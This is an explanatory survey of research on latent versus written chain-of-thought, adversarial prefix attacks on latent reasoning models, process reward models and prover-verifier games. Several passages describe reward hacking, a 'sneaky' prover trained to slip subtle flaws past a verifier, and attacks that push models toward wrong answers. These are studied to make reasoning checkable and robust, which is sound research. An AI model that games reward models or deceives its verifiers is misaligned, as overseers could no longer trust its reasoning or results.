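Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, argue that reasoning in text is better at arithmetic than reasoning in continuous vectors because choosing a word removes small errors. A digital telephone line works in the same way, with each relay restoring slightly distorted pulses to a clean 0 or 1, while an analogue line amplifies the distortion along with the voice.

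Suppose a model working on the pencil problem has written "the pupils take", and its scores are 6 for "80" and 4 for "75". Noise that shifts each score by less than 1 can't change which is higher, so the next input is still exactly the embedding of "80". The same applies at every later step, so the whole chain is unchanged.

This safety margin depends on the model's confidence. If the most likely word has probability $p$, its score exceeds the runner-up's by at least $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This minimum is about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.4 when $p$ is 0.6.

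A vector has no such margin. Let $f$ be one step of latent reasoning, $h_k^*$ the vector after $k$ steps without noise, and $h_k$ the vector with noise. Suppose each step adds independent noise $\epsilon_k$ with mean zero and variance $s^2$ in each of the $d$ dimensions. The error $E_k = h_k - h_k^*$ is then

$$E_k = f(h_{k-1}) - f(h_{k-1}^*) + \epsilon_k$$

The *Lipschitz constant* $L$ is the largest factor by which $f$ can stretch the distance between two vectors, so the difference between the two $f$ terms is at most $L$ times as long as the previous error. To get the expected squared error, we square both sides and average. The product of the old error and the new noise averages to zero, because the two are independent and the noise has mean zero. The new noise itself contributes $ds^2$. Therefore

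$$\mathbb{E}\|E_k\|^2 \le L^2\,\mathbb{E}\|E_{k-1}\|^2 + ds^2$$

Starting with no error and applying this $M$ times gives $ds^2(1 + L^2 + L^4 + \dots + L^{2(M-1)})$, which adds up to

$$\mathbb{E}\|E_M\|^2 \le ds^2\,\frac{1-L^{2M}}{1-L^2}$$

If $L$ is 1, the bound is $Mds^2$. After 20 steps, the squared error can be about 5 times that of a single step when $L$ is 0.9, 20 times when $L$ is 1, and 211 times when $L$ is 1.1.

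Zou and colleagues write the final result with an equals sign, but their proof establishes only an upper limit. Equality would require every step to multiply every error by exactly $L$. An upper limit doesn't show that errors build up in practice, since a network may stretch a few differences and shrink most others. When $L$ is 0.9, the squared error never exceeds 5.3 times that of a single step, however long the chain. Zou and colleagues also observed that Coconut's successive vectors move closer together, which suggests, if anything, that its steps shrink errors.

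Their theorem for text is also limited, because it assumes that no disturbance is large enough to change a word. A disturbance that only just exceeds the margin can make the model write 75 instead of 80, and every later step then starts from 75. Such errors accumulate along a chain like any other wrong step, although a reader or the model itself can see the 75 and correct it.

The theorem also covers only noise in the final scores. Language models store intermediate vectors from earlier words and reuse them, so noise deeper in the network can persist after the model has chosen a word.

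### Tests with added noise

Zou and colleagues tested their argument by training GPT-2 to reason in text and in continuous vectors (Coconut), then adding random noise to its hidden states. On GSM8K, the text model's accuracy stayed level at first and then dropped sharply as the noise increased, while Coconut's declined from the start. The text model's pattern resembled the plateau and precipice that Lenat and Feigenbaum saw in expert systems, but here the plateau was an advantage at low noise.

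This result is partly due to the design of the test. The researchers added noise to the text model just before it chose a word, where noise can do harm only by changing that word. In Coconut, they added the noise directly to the vector that the model passed on. Coconut also withstood the noise much better on ProsQA than on GSM8K, probably because GSM8K requires arithmetic with exact numbers, while ProsQA only requires a choice between two categories.

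Liu and colleagues found little sign of accumulating errors on a different task, continuing strings of symbols from an artificial grammar. When they added noise of up to 15 per cent of the largest value in a model's vectors, Coconut's accuracy fell only from 37.4 to 36.3 per cent, and that of their own system, JEPA-Reasoner, fell from 45.9 to 44.7 per cent. But these chains had only four and eight vectors, so errors had few steps over which to accumulate.

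JEPA-Reasoner uses one network to reason entirely in vectors and a second to turn the finished chain into text. A badly chosen word therefore can't disrupt the reasoning, but correcting the text wouldn't fix a mistake in the reasoning either.

The researchers also replaced 30 per cent of the input symbols with wrong ones and compared JEPA-Reasoner with an ordinary model that produces one symbol at a time. The results depended on how far ahead the models had to predict. The ordinary model was more accurate on the first symbol and kept a larger share of its original accuracy. On the second, JEPA-Reasoner kept the larger share (66 per cent against 59), but the ordinary model was still more accurate (54.4 per cent against 49.2). JEPA-Reasoner was ahead on both measures by the fourth symbol.

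Latent reasoning isn't always worse than reasoning in text at arithmetic either. JEPA-Reasoner solved 51.9 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 20.8 per cent for an ordinary model trained on the same data. But that ordinary model was weak for its size. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which is only slightly larger and reasons in text, scores 44.4 per cent.

### Prefixes designed to mislead

Random noise is a milder test than a deliberate attack. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for short strings of words and symbols that make a model answer wrongly when placed before a question. The strings almost never changed the question's correct answer.

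One of their targets was CODI, a latent model built from Llama 3.2 1B. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that CODI learns to give correct answers and to match the hidden states of a text-reasoning model at certain steps. Another target, CoLaR, was built from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The table pairs each latent model with its underlying text model and gives results on 300 GSM8K questions.

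| | Accuracy without prefix | Accuracy with five-token prefix | Correct answers kept after an irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (text) | 40.67% | 25.33% | 73% |
| CODI (vectors) | 56.00% | 3.89% | 64% |
| DeepSeek (text) | 77.33% | 61.44% | 86% |
| CoLaR (vectors) | 27.33% | 0.22% | 32% |

With a five-token prefix, CODI kept about 7 per cent of its original accuracy and Llama kept 62 per cent. But the attack probably suits latent models better than text models. It calculates how a tiny change to each part of the prefix would affect the score of a wrong answer, tries the most promising replacements and repeats. The attacker can trace this effect through every vector of a latent model to the answer, but each word choice in a text model interrupts the tracing, because a tiny change in the words' scores usually doesn't change which word is chosen. Chen and colleagues spell out the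 calculation only for latent models. The text models may therefore have held up partly because the attack on them was weaker, and an attacker with a different search method might do better.

The last column comes from a test without this problem. The researchers gave every model the same 30 true but irrelevant sentences, such as "A bicycle has 2 wheels", placing them one at a time before each question. The gap between CODI and Llama shrank to 9 percentage points, but CoLaR still did far worse than DeepSeek. The latent models were more brittle in this test as well, by amounts that varied greatly.

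Three-token prefixes did more damage when they could include numbers. They lowered CODI's accuracy to 7.78 per cent when the search could use any token, compared with 26 per cent when it could use only non-numerical tokens. CODI's sensitivity to numbers may come more from its training than from its use of vectors. Llama is a general-purpose model, whereas CODI had further training on arithmetic problems, in which nearly every number matters. A fairer comparison would give Llama the same further training with written steps. All the latent models in these text-only tests were also small, ranging from 124 million to about 2 billion parameters.

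Chen and colleagues then checked whether the vectors were responsible for the failures. They gave CODI the attacked questions with the vectors it had produced for the original questions, and accuracy recovered from 2.67 to 25.67 per cent. The same swap did almost nothing for another latent model, RoT. In LVR, a model that reasons about images, replacing every latent vector with zeros left accuracy on one test unchanged at 72 per cent. If a model barely uses its vectors, its failures are weak evidence about latent reasoning. By contrast, restoring the original written reasoning of Qwen3-0.6B, a small text model, raised its accuracy on attacked questions from 32.33 to 70.33 per cent, so its readable steps evidently influenced its answers.

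### Speaking some steps aloud

If choosing words protects exact information, a model could write down only the parts that need protection. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) built VITAL on this idea in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*. A small added network decides at each step whether to output a word or pass on a vector. For training, the researchers kept the 20% of words in each step that a separate model rated most important and replaced the rest with vectors. Numbers make up a much larger share of the words VITAL outputs than of the words in a full chain of thought.

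With Llama 3.2 1B, VITAL solved 46.0 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 33.2 per cent for Coconut and 49.4 per cent for full-text reasoning. It used about 11 steps per problem, counting both words and vectors, while full-text reasoning used 28. VITAL also lost less accuracy than Coconut when the researchers added noise.

Scores depended on which words were kept. On four arithmetic datasets with Qwen3-1.7B, keeping the least important words gave an average of 62.1 per cent, about the same as Coconut's 62.0. Keeping the most important words gave 65.4 per cent, and full text gave 71.3. Putting information into words seems to help only when later steps need it.

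Another approach makes each step discrete without using ordinary words. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned written solutions into images, compressed the images and grouped the results into a vocabulary of 10,000 codes. Their system, DLR, chooses one code after another as a language model chooses words, so small disturbances disappear in the same way. A separate decoder translates the codes into approximate English. For a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the translation had the right arithmetic but gave the distances in miles. A reader couldn't tell whether the model or the decoder made the mistake.

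With Qwen3-4B, DLR solved 62.2 per cent of GSM8K using six or seven codes per problem, while reasoning in text solved 83.1 per cent using about 120 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, text did better relative to DLR with larger models. DLR was 4.8 points ahead with a 2-billion-parameter model, 11.2 points behind with 4 billion and 15.4 points behind with 8 billion. The comparison probably overstates DLR's relative performance, because DLR had an extra stage of training by trial and error that the text models did not.

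Both teams also tested their models on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K, then on GSM-Hard.

| | Text | Coconut | Mixed or discrete design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.4 → 11.6 | 33.2 → 7.0 | 46.0 → 9.5 (VITAL) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 → 36.5 | 60.2 → 25.3 | 64.1 → 30.1 (VITAL) |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.1 → 52.3 | 16.9 → 5.4 | 62.2 → 19.3 (DLR) |

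With Llama, all three methods lost between 77 and 79 per cent of their accuracy, so text was hardly less brittle than vectors. With Qwen3-1.7B, text lost 47 per cent, VITAL 53 and Coconut 58. With Qwen3-4B, text lost only 37 per cent, while Coconut and DLR both lost nearly 70. Text was therefore the least brittle method with the stronger models. DLR's discrete codes did not make it as robust as text, possibly because codes based on typical solutions can't represent an arbitrary seven-digit number exactly.

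Coconut's very low score with Qwen3-4B is an unreliable guide to the method. Chang and colleagues took that figure from earlier work, and Zhou and colleagues got 60.2 per cent using Coconut with a smaller model from the same family. Results for latent reasoning evidently depend heavily on how a team trains the model.

### Training with vectors, then reasoning in words

The best evidence that vectors can reduce brittleness comes from models that use them only during training. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems by reinforcing the attempts that reached the right answer. At each reasoning step, the model received a blend of the embeddings of all candidate words, weighted by their probabilities, with random noise added. When tested after training, the models generally performed better with ordinary words than with blends,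 even if they had trained with blends.

The clearest benefit appeared when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and tested it on the harder problems of MATH-500. The model scored 44.4 per cent on MATH-500 before this training, 20.2 per cent after ordinary training with words, and 44.7 per cent after training with blends. Both trained versions did about equally well on GSM8K itself. In this case, training with blends prevented severe brittleness under distribution shift, and the finished model still reasoned in readable words.

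The benefit was smaller or absent elsewhere. When the researchers trained smaller models on problems like those in MATH-500, ordinary training gave higher scores on that test, with 49.1 per cent against 44.5 for Llama 3.2 3B and 59.0 against 54.7 for Qwen 2.5 3B.

The benefit may not come from mixing several words. In another version, the model received the embedding of practically a single word, plus noise. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.6 per cent on MATH-500 with this version, almost the same as with blends. The noise during training may have made the model better at handling unfamiliar inputs.

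The largest models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters. None of the studies names a leading commercial model that reasons in continuous vectors. Companies publish little about the internal design of their best models, so outsiders can't rule out that one does.

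## Breaking questions into parts and supervising each step

A model may write out steps that are unsound or that it doesn't use to reach its answer. Developers could instead decide what the steps should be and train a system to do each one properly. Ought, the research group behind the AI research assistant Elicit, argued for this approach. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun contrast two kinds of system. An outcome-based system learns from its final results, so training can change its parts in any way that improves those results. A *process-based* system consists of steps that people understand and supervise directly.

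One of their examples is finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system clarifies the question and searches for papers. It then checks whether each study covers people similar to that person, assigned treatments at random and has a low risk of bias. It discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest. Each step is a short task that a person can demonstrate and judge. Breaking a long task into short ones that make sense on their own is called *factored cognition*.

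The short-term argument is that many important tasks have no usable results to learn from. It could take thirty years to learn whether a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects deserves a reward, but people can judge the steps behind it today. Stuhlmüller and Byun also worry that, in the long term, capable systems will game any measure of results, for example by tampering with sensors. A system whose parts each have a known role would have less opportunity to do this.

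They concede that training all the parts together can almost always improve a given score, but that the parts then lose their separate meanings. In image recognition and language processing, end-to-end networks replaced more structured systems and did much better on standard tests. The proposal depends on process-based systems performing about as well as end-to-end ones, because otherwise developers will be under pressure to abandon them. One reader of the essay thought developers would face that pressure anyway. Another pointed out that training only on results can produce a system that misbehaves under distribution shift, which gives developers a practical reason to care about the process.

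### Judgement that nobody can spell out

The essay *Limits to Legibility* questions whether experts can break their skill into steps. Its main example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo searches through possible sequences of moves, which anyone can follow on a board. But a neural network estimates how promising each position is, based on a huge number of earlier games, and nobody can trace its estimates back to particular games. Human experts also combine explicit reasoning with trained intuition.

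According to the essay, demanding explanations can do harm in several ways. People may invent an argument for a conclusion they reached by intuition, so refuting the argument doesn't change their minds. Similarly, AlphaGo could show a few sequences of moves chosen because they agree with its network, which would be persuasive but not explain the network's judgement. A Go master who played only the moves that are easiest to justify would play worse. And someone whose weak explanation is refuted may give up a sound intuition.

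This is a good argument against requiring a reason for every judgement, but it doesn't rule out a process-based system. One step in such a system can be to have a neural network estimate how promising a position is. Chain of Code similarly uses a language model to judge whether a remark is sarcastic. The essay's own remedy is to describe the experience behind an intuition and how often such intuitions have been right.

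Such a record is easy to compile in Go, where every game has a clear result. It is much harder for thirty-year forecasts, where experts have had little feedback to train their intuition. The essay applies its argument to disagreements about the risks of AI, but acknowledges that a newcomer can't settle these by having the experts play each other, as they could in Go. An unexplained judgement deserves less trust in such a field than in Go.

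A related objection in online discussions of process supervision is that developers can have only two of three things: superhuman ability, a faithful transcript of the reasoning, and a transcript that people can read. Chess endgame tables, for example, list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left, but no short explanation covers all the entries.

One reply is that a system at human level, with faithful and readable transcripts, could already do a lot of useful work, including research on AI safety. People can also check reasoning that nobody understands as a whole. For example, a chess endgame table entry saying that White can force mate within 12 moves is correct if White has a move after which every Black reply leads to a position listed as mate within 11. A person can check any single entry this way, and a program can check them all, without learning why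 the position is won.

### Answering sub-questions separately

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested factored cognition on a language model from Anthropic in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The model broke this into two sub-questions about when each band formed, answered 1996 and 2004, and then used these dates to answer the original question.

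In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the model writes the sub-questions and their answers in one continuous text, with the original question in its context. In *factored decomposition*, it answers each sub-question in a separate context that doesn't contain the original question. Anything in the original question that might bias the model can't affect those answers unless a sub-question repeats it.

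Nobody can observe directly what led the model to its answer, so the researchers used indirect tests of faithfulness:

- **Cutting the reasoning short.** They removed the later steps and asked for an answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need those steps. A higher score means that it relied on more of its reasoning.
- **Adding a mistake.** They had the model insert an error into one step and rewrite the steps after it. If the final answer doesn't change, the model was probably ignoring its reasoning.
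- **Suggesting a wrong answer.** They added a remark that the user thought a particular wrong option was correct. If accuracy falls and the reasoning never mentions the remark, something other than the stated reasoning influenced the answer.

The table shows the results on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections.

| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
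|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Reliance on later steps (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an added mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Factored decomposition was the most faithful on all three tests but lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. Accuracy was still above the 79.7 per cent the model reached when it saw example questions and answered without any steps. Sometimes the model wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, then kept repeating it. Training might reduce such errors, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues only gave the model instructions and examples. They also tested only one model.

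The wrong suggestion is a small, irrelevant change, so the last row also measures brittleness. Subtracting the losses from the ordinary scores leaves about 73 per cent for factored decomposition, 65 for chain of thought and 57 for chain-of-thought decomposition. Factored decomposition had the lowest ordinary accuracy of the three but was the least brittle here. Splitting up the question wasn't enough by itself, since chain-of-thought decomposition, which does this in a single context, did worst. In another test, where the correct option in every example was A, none of the three methods lost more than 3 points.

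The added mistakes may also show a risk of faithful reasoning. When a model relies on its steps, an error in one of them is more likely to make its answer wrong, so the steps need to be accurate or somebody needs to check them.

### A judge trained on individual steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that supervising steps could raise accuracy. They used a fixed model to write solutions to competition mathematics problems and trained *reward models*, which score solutions, to choose among them. An outcome reward model learns from labels marking whole solutions as right or wrong, while a *process reward model* learns from labels on individual steps.

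One problem in Lightman and colleagues' paper asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than three times the numerator. Suppose a solution correctly reaches 5x = 6x − 14 but then concludes that x is 7 instead of 14. An outcome label would mark the whole solution wrong, while step labels would mark only the last line wrong. They think this precision explains most of the benefit of step labels, because most solutions to hard problems contain an error and marking another one wrong adds little information.

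The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(\text{step } t \text{ is correct})$$

If four steps score 0.99 and a fifth scores 0.1, multiplying them gives the solution a score of about 0.096, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

People labelled about 800,000 individual steps. On 500 test problems, the process reward model chose from up to 1,860 solutions per problem and picked a correct one 78.2 per cent of the time. It clearly beat both the outcome reward model and a majority vote among the solutions' answers, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

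The process reward model also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which tested a modest distribution shift. It picked a correct solution for 72.9 per cent of them, compared with 63.8 per cent for the outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent for majority voting. The outcome reward model did worse than majority voting in calculus, chemistry and physics, and beat it overall only because of the mathematics competition questions. The four tests were small, with 45 to 84 questions each, but the process reward model came first in all of them.

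The two reward models had different training data, so the researchers ran a second comparison with smaller models and identical solutions. They used the large process reward model instead of people to label the solutions. Training on steps again worked better than training on outcomes, at every amount of data. Training on outcomes worked better when the large model labelled whole solutions than when a program checked only their final answers, because the program also marks solutions as correct when they reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

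Lightman and colleagues call this a "negative alignment tax", since the safer method was also more accurate. But their experiment compared ways of training a judge, with both reward models choosing among the same written solutions, so it doesn't show that making the reasoning itself more legible improves accuracy. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did change how the model reasoned, and they found a loss of accuracy.

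Even the advantage for the judge may depend on how many step labels are available. Lightman and colleagues report that in 2022 Uesato and colleagues found similar final accuracy on grade-school mathematics whether they supervised each step or only the final answer. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to their own much larger set of step labels.

### Why DeepSeek abandoned step rewards

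Choosing among finished solutions is easier than training a model to write better ones. In training, the model that writes the solutions adapts to the reward model and may learn to exploit its errors, which is called *reward hacking*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a process reward model rewards steps that merely look plausible, the model writing them may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Lightman and colleagues did not run into this problem because they left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged.

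The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1 and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people can't label enough steps. The company also found that a learned reward model encourages reward hacking, and that retraining it takes more computation. DeepSeek says process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but it judged that their benefit in large-scale training didn't justify the extra computation. It adds that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

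DeepSeek instead used an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the final answer is right, plus a reward for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. Fixed rules checked the mathematics answers, and test cases checked programs. During this training, the score of the first version, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024. DeepSeek left the reasoning unconstrained because it suspected that imitating human reasoning would limit what the model could discover, which resembles the argument about Go masters in *Limits to Legibility*. The reasoning became harder to read, and DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language.

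R1-Zero is strong evidence that a model can learn to reason well without step labels when its answers are easy to check. It is much weaker evidence about the forecasts and policy decisions that Ought had in mind. DeepSeek acknowledges that its approach depends on a reliable reward, which is hard to define for open-ended writing.

### Labelling steps automatically

Since human labels are expensive, many researchers label steps by sampling. A model continues a partial solution several times, and the step counts as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that this is unreliable because a model may recover from a bad step or make a mistake after a good one. Sampling therefore measures whether a solution can still succeed rather than whether the step is right.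 In the pencil problem, if a solution began "7 boxes hold 74 pencils" and one continuation corrected this to 84, the wrong first step would count as correct.

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained separate process reward models on labels from people, a language model judge, and sampling. They tested how well each model could find the first error in a solution. The error-finding score, out of 100, combines how often a model located the error in faulty solutions with how often it accepted correct ones. The last column shows how often the model picked a correct answer from eight solutions, averaged over seven sets of problems.

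| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Error-finding, grade-school problems | Error-finding, olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) | Correct pick from eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |
| Language model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| Sampling | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |

Sampled labels worked best on easy problems but were far more brittle than human labels. Their error-finding score fell by almost three quarters on the hardest problems, while the score for human labels fell by about a third. The human labels, which covered only one collection of competition problems, carried over well to harder ones.

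The order reverses in the last column, and a majority vote beat all three with 66.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues point out that this test checks only the final answer. The model that wrote the solutions sometimes reached the right answer through faulty steps, so a judge that misses those faults can score better than one that catches them. Many existing process reward models also gave their lowest score to the final step, which suggests that they had shifted towards judging the answer instead of the steps. The difference from OpenAI's results may be partly due to the number of solutions, since a good judge helps more when there are more solutions to choose from.

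To fix this, they kept only the solutions for which sampling and the language model agreed on where the error was. This discarded about 60 per cent of the data. The resulting reward model found errors much better than one trained on sampled labels alone, and about as well as one trained on all the language model's labels.

Later work suggests that human step labels may be less necessary than they seemed. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) argues that models acquire some ability to judge steps just from learning to solve problems through reinforcement. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model examine a solution's steps before judging its answer, and rewards it only if that judgement is right. Careful examination should make a right judgement more likely, so this training can improve step-checking without step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning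 State Propagation* (2026) reports a reward model that was slightly better at choosing among solutions than the one Zhang and colleagues released, although the older model had used additional large-scale step supervision. But this comparison again tests final answers, which can favour a lenient reward model.

Researchers still disagree about how to use such judges in training. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that rewarding only outcomes can leave a model's reasoning brittle or inconsistent even when accuracy improves, and proposes mixing the two kinds of reward. With a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the reward is

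$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

where $R_{\text{process}}$ is the proportion of correct steps. Mixing limits how much a model can gain from plausible but wrong steps, though it doesn't make the judge any harder to fool. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns that reward hacking makes it risky to use process reward models as the main source of reward. Prover-verifier training tackles this by retraining the judge on solutions written to deceive it.

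Most of the evidence for process reward models still comes from mathematics, as *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) notes. Final answers in mathematics are easy to check, so step supervision is least needed there. When an AI system carries out a long task, such as booking travel, it may be unclear until the task is over whether a single action was right.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids learned judges by declaring input and output types for each building block of a program, which a computer can check exactly. A model can't use persuasive wording to pass such a check. But, like the Python interpreter, the check would still accept `7 * 10` in the pencil problem.

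## Training solutions that a weaker model can check

A judge trained on a fixed set of solutions can miss unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. One remedy is to train another model to produce such mistakes, then add them to the judge's training examples. The idea comes from *interactive proofs* in computer science, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak but trusted verifier that a claim is true. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues turned this into a game between two neural networks.

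Training rewards the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover sends the verifier a message and is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no. If the correct answer is yes, both networks gain from an honest message. If it is no, the prover gains only by misleading the verifier, so the verifier should learn to rely only on what it can check.

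### Looking for a blue plus sign

In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue cells contained a blue plus sign. It could look at only part of the grid, so it relied on the prover for a location. The prover learned to send the position of the plus. When there wasn't one, it sent the position of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier checked that patch and answered no.

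Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and attacked it, by training the prover further and by adjusting the messages directly. The verifier still recognised every blue plus, and the attacks almost never fooled it. The researchers also trained another verifier with a cooperative prover, which always argued for the right answer. That verifier recognised every plus too, but the same attacks fooled it every time. A cooperative prover can signal the answer with what Anil and colleagues call a "tell", so the verifier can answer correctly without learning to check the grid.

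The game works only if the verifier commits to a rule first, before anyone sees the problem, knowing that the prover will respond to that rule as well as it can. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit any information in its messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry none. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing its strategy, it can pick "always yes" or "always no" to suit that problem and learn nothing about checking. If both commit at once, they can get stuck with the verifier ignoring the prover. When the verifier commits first and neither player can gain by changing its strategy, the game is in a *verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium*. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier also commits before seeing the problem, such an equilibrium always gives a reliable way of checking.

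### Helpful and sneaky solutions

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to grade-school word problems, using language models from the GPT-4 family. Their prover chooses an answer and writes a solution, and the verifier scores how likely the solution is to be correct. They aimed for checkability, which combines completeness (the prover writes correct solutions that the verifier accepts) with soundness (the verifier accepts no incorrect solution).

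One model plays two roles, *helpful* and *sneaky*, depending on its prompt. Training favours convincing solutions in both roles, but right ones in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. The sneaky prompt contains instructions to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without making it too obvious.

Training alternates between the two models:

1. The verifier sees pairs of solutions to the same problem, and training teaches it to score right ones above wrong ones. At first, all the solutions come from the untrained prover. In later rounds, some come from the provers of earlier rounds, so they include the tricks that worked before.
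2. The prover then learns by trial and error to write solutions that earn more reward from this verifier, in both roles.

Both models return to their starting weights at the beginning of each round, and only the verifier's examples carry over. The two models train on separate halves of the problems.

### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues proved a version of Anil and colleagues' result for this game. Let $v$ be the verifier's score for a solution, from 0 for certain rejection to 1 for certain acceptance. Let $q$ be 1 if the solution fits the prover's role (right when helpful, wrong when sneaky) and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem needs a reward $r(v, q)$ with two properties:

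$$r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 0) \text{ for all } v_1, v_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 1) \text{ whenever } v_1 > v_2$$

A solution that fits the prover's role must always get a higher reward than one that doesn't. Among solutions that fit, a more convincing one must get a higher reward. Under these conditions, the game is in a verifier-leading equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness both hold.

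We can show by contradiction that an equilibrium implies both. A verifier could avoid all errors by judging every solution correctly, so at equilibrium it makes none on the solutions it receives. If the helpful prover had a wrong answer to some problem, it could get a higher reward by switching to a right one. If one of its right solutions scored below 1, the verifier would be making an error. If any wrong solution scored above 0, the sneaky prover could get a higher reward by using it.

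Real training doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. The proof allows the prover to be any function from problems to solutions, whereas a language model can represent only some functions and picks its words partly at random. The proof also assumes that a perfect verifier exists, which may be false when the verifier is a small network. Even if an equilibrium exists, alternating training may not find it. The reward that worked best in practice also violates the first condition.

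In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) object to Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness, which requires the prover to be right on every problem. A model that makes some mistakes could still be perfectly checkable if the verifier accepted all its right solutions and rejected all its wrong ones. Kim and Lee therefore require acceptance only when the answer is right, which separates checkability from accuracy.

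### The reward for one batch

The prover writes a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. Let $V'$ be a solution's score from the verifier minus the batch average. In practice these scores can be any number, not just 0 to 1. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

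Suppose the helpful prover writes three solutions with scores of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.7, which average 0.3. The last column shows the rewards under an alternative that Kirchner and colleagues also tried, where the reward is the verifier's score if the solution fits the prover's role and −2 if it doesn't.

| Verifier's score | Answer | $V'$ | Reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
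| 0.4 | wrong | 0.1 | −0.1 | −2 |
| −0.7 | right | −1.0 | −1 | −0.7 |

The third solution is correct but unconvincing, and it earns much less than the wrong solution above it. It would earn −1 even if it scored only slightly below average. Even if all three solutions in a batch were correct and scored 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, two would earn −1.

This may be one source of the legibility tax. If a method solves hard problems but gets low scores from a small verifier, the reward steers the prover away from it. This is an inference from the formula, and the experiments did not isolate the effect.

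Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because it made training work better. Under the alternative reward, the sneaky prover didn't need steadily more training to fool each new verifier. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions drifted into different styles, and that the verifier learned to recognise the style, another "tell", instead of checking the mathematics. A very small classifier could distinguish the two roles' solutions throughout training with the alternative reward. With the preferred reward, it could do so in early rounds but was close to guessing by the last. They didn't test the alternative reward with human readers, so we don't know whether it would have produced equally legible solutions with a smaller loss of accuracy.

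### What people could check in 45 seconds

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover only to get the right answer. This gave the highest accuracy, but the solutions grew longer, included several methods for each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible.

They then asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, giving them 45 seconds for each one and no calculator or scratch paper. The contractors judged solutions from the correctness-only model less accurately and more slowly than those from the untrained prover. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the research, reports nearly twice as many errors. The decline was worst on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where a human check would be most useful.

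Checkability training avoided this decline. By the final round, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the untrained prover's, and the model solved many more problems than before training. Its solutions had become explicit and rather plodding. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The untrained prover immediately calculated Shawna's age and then her father's. After five rounds, the prover first restated Aliya's age, then introduced and explained each calculation.

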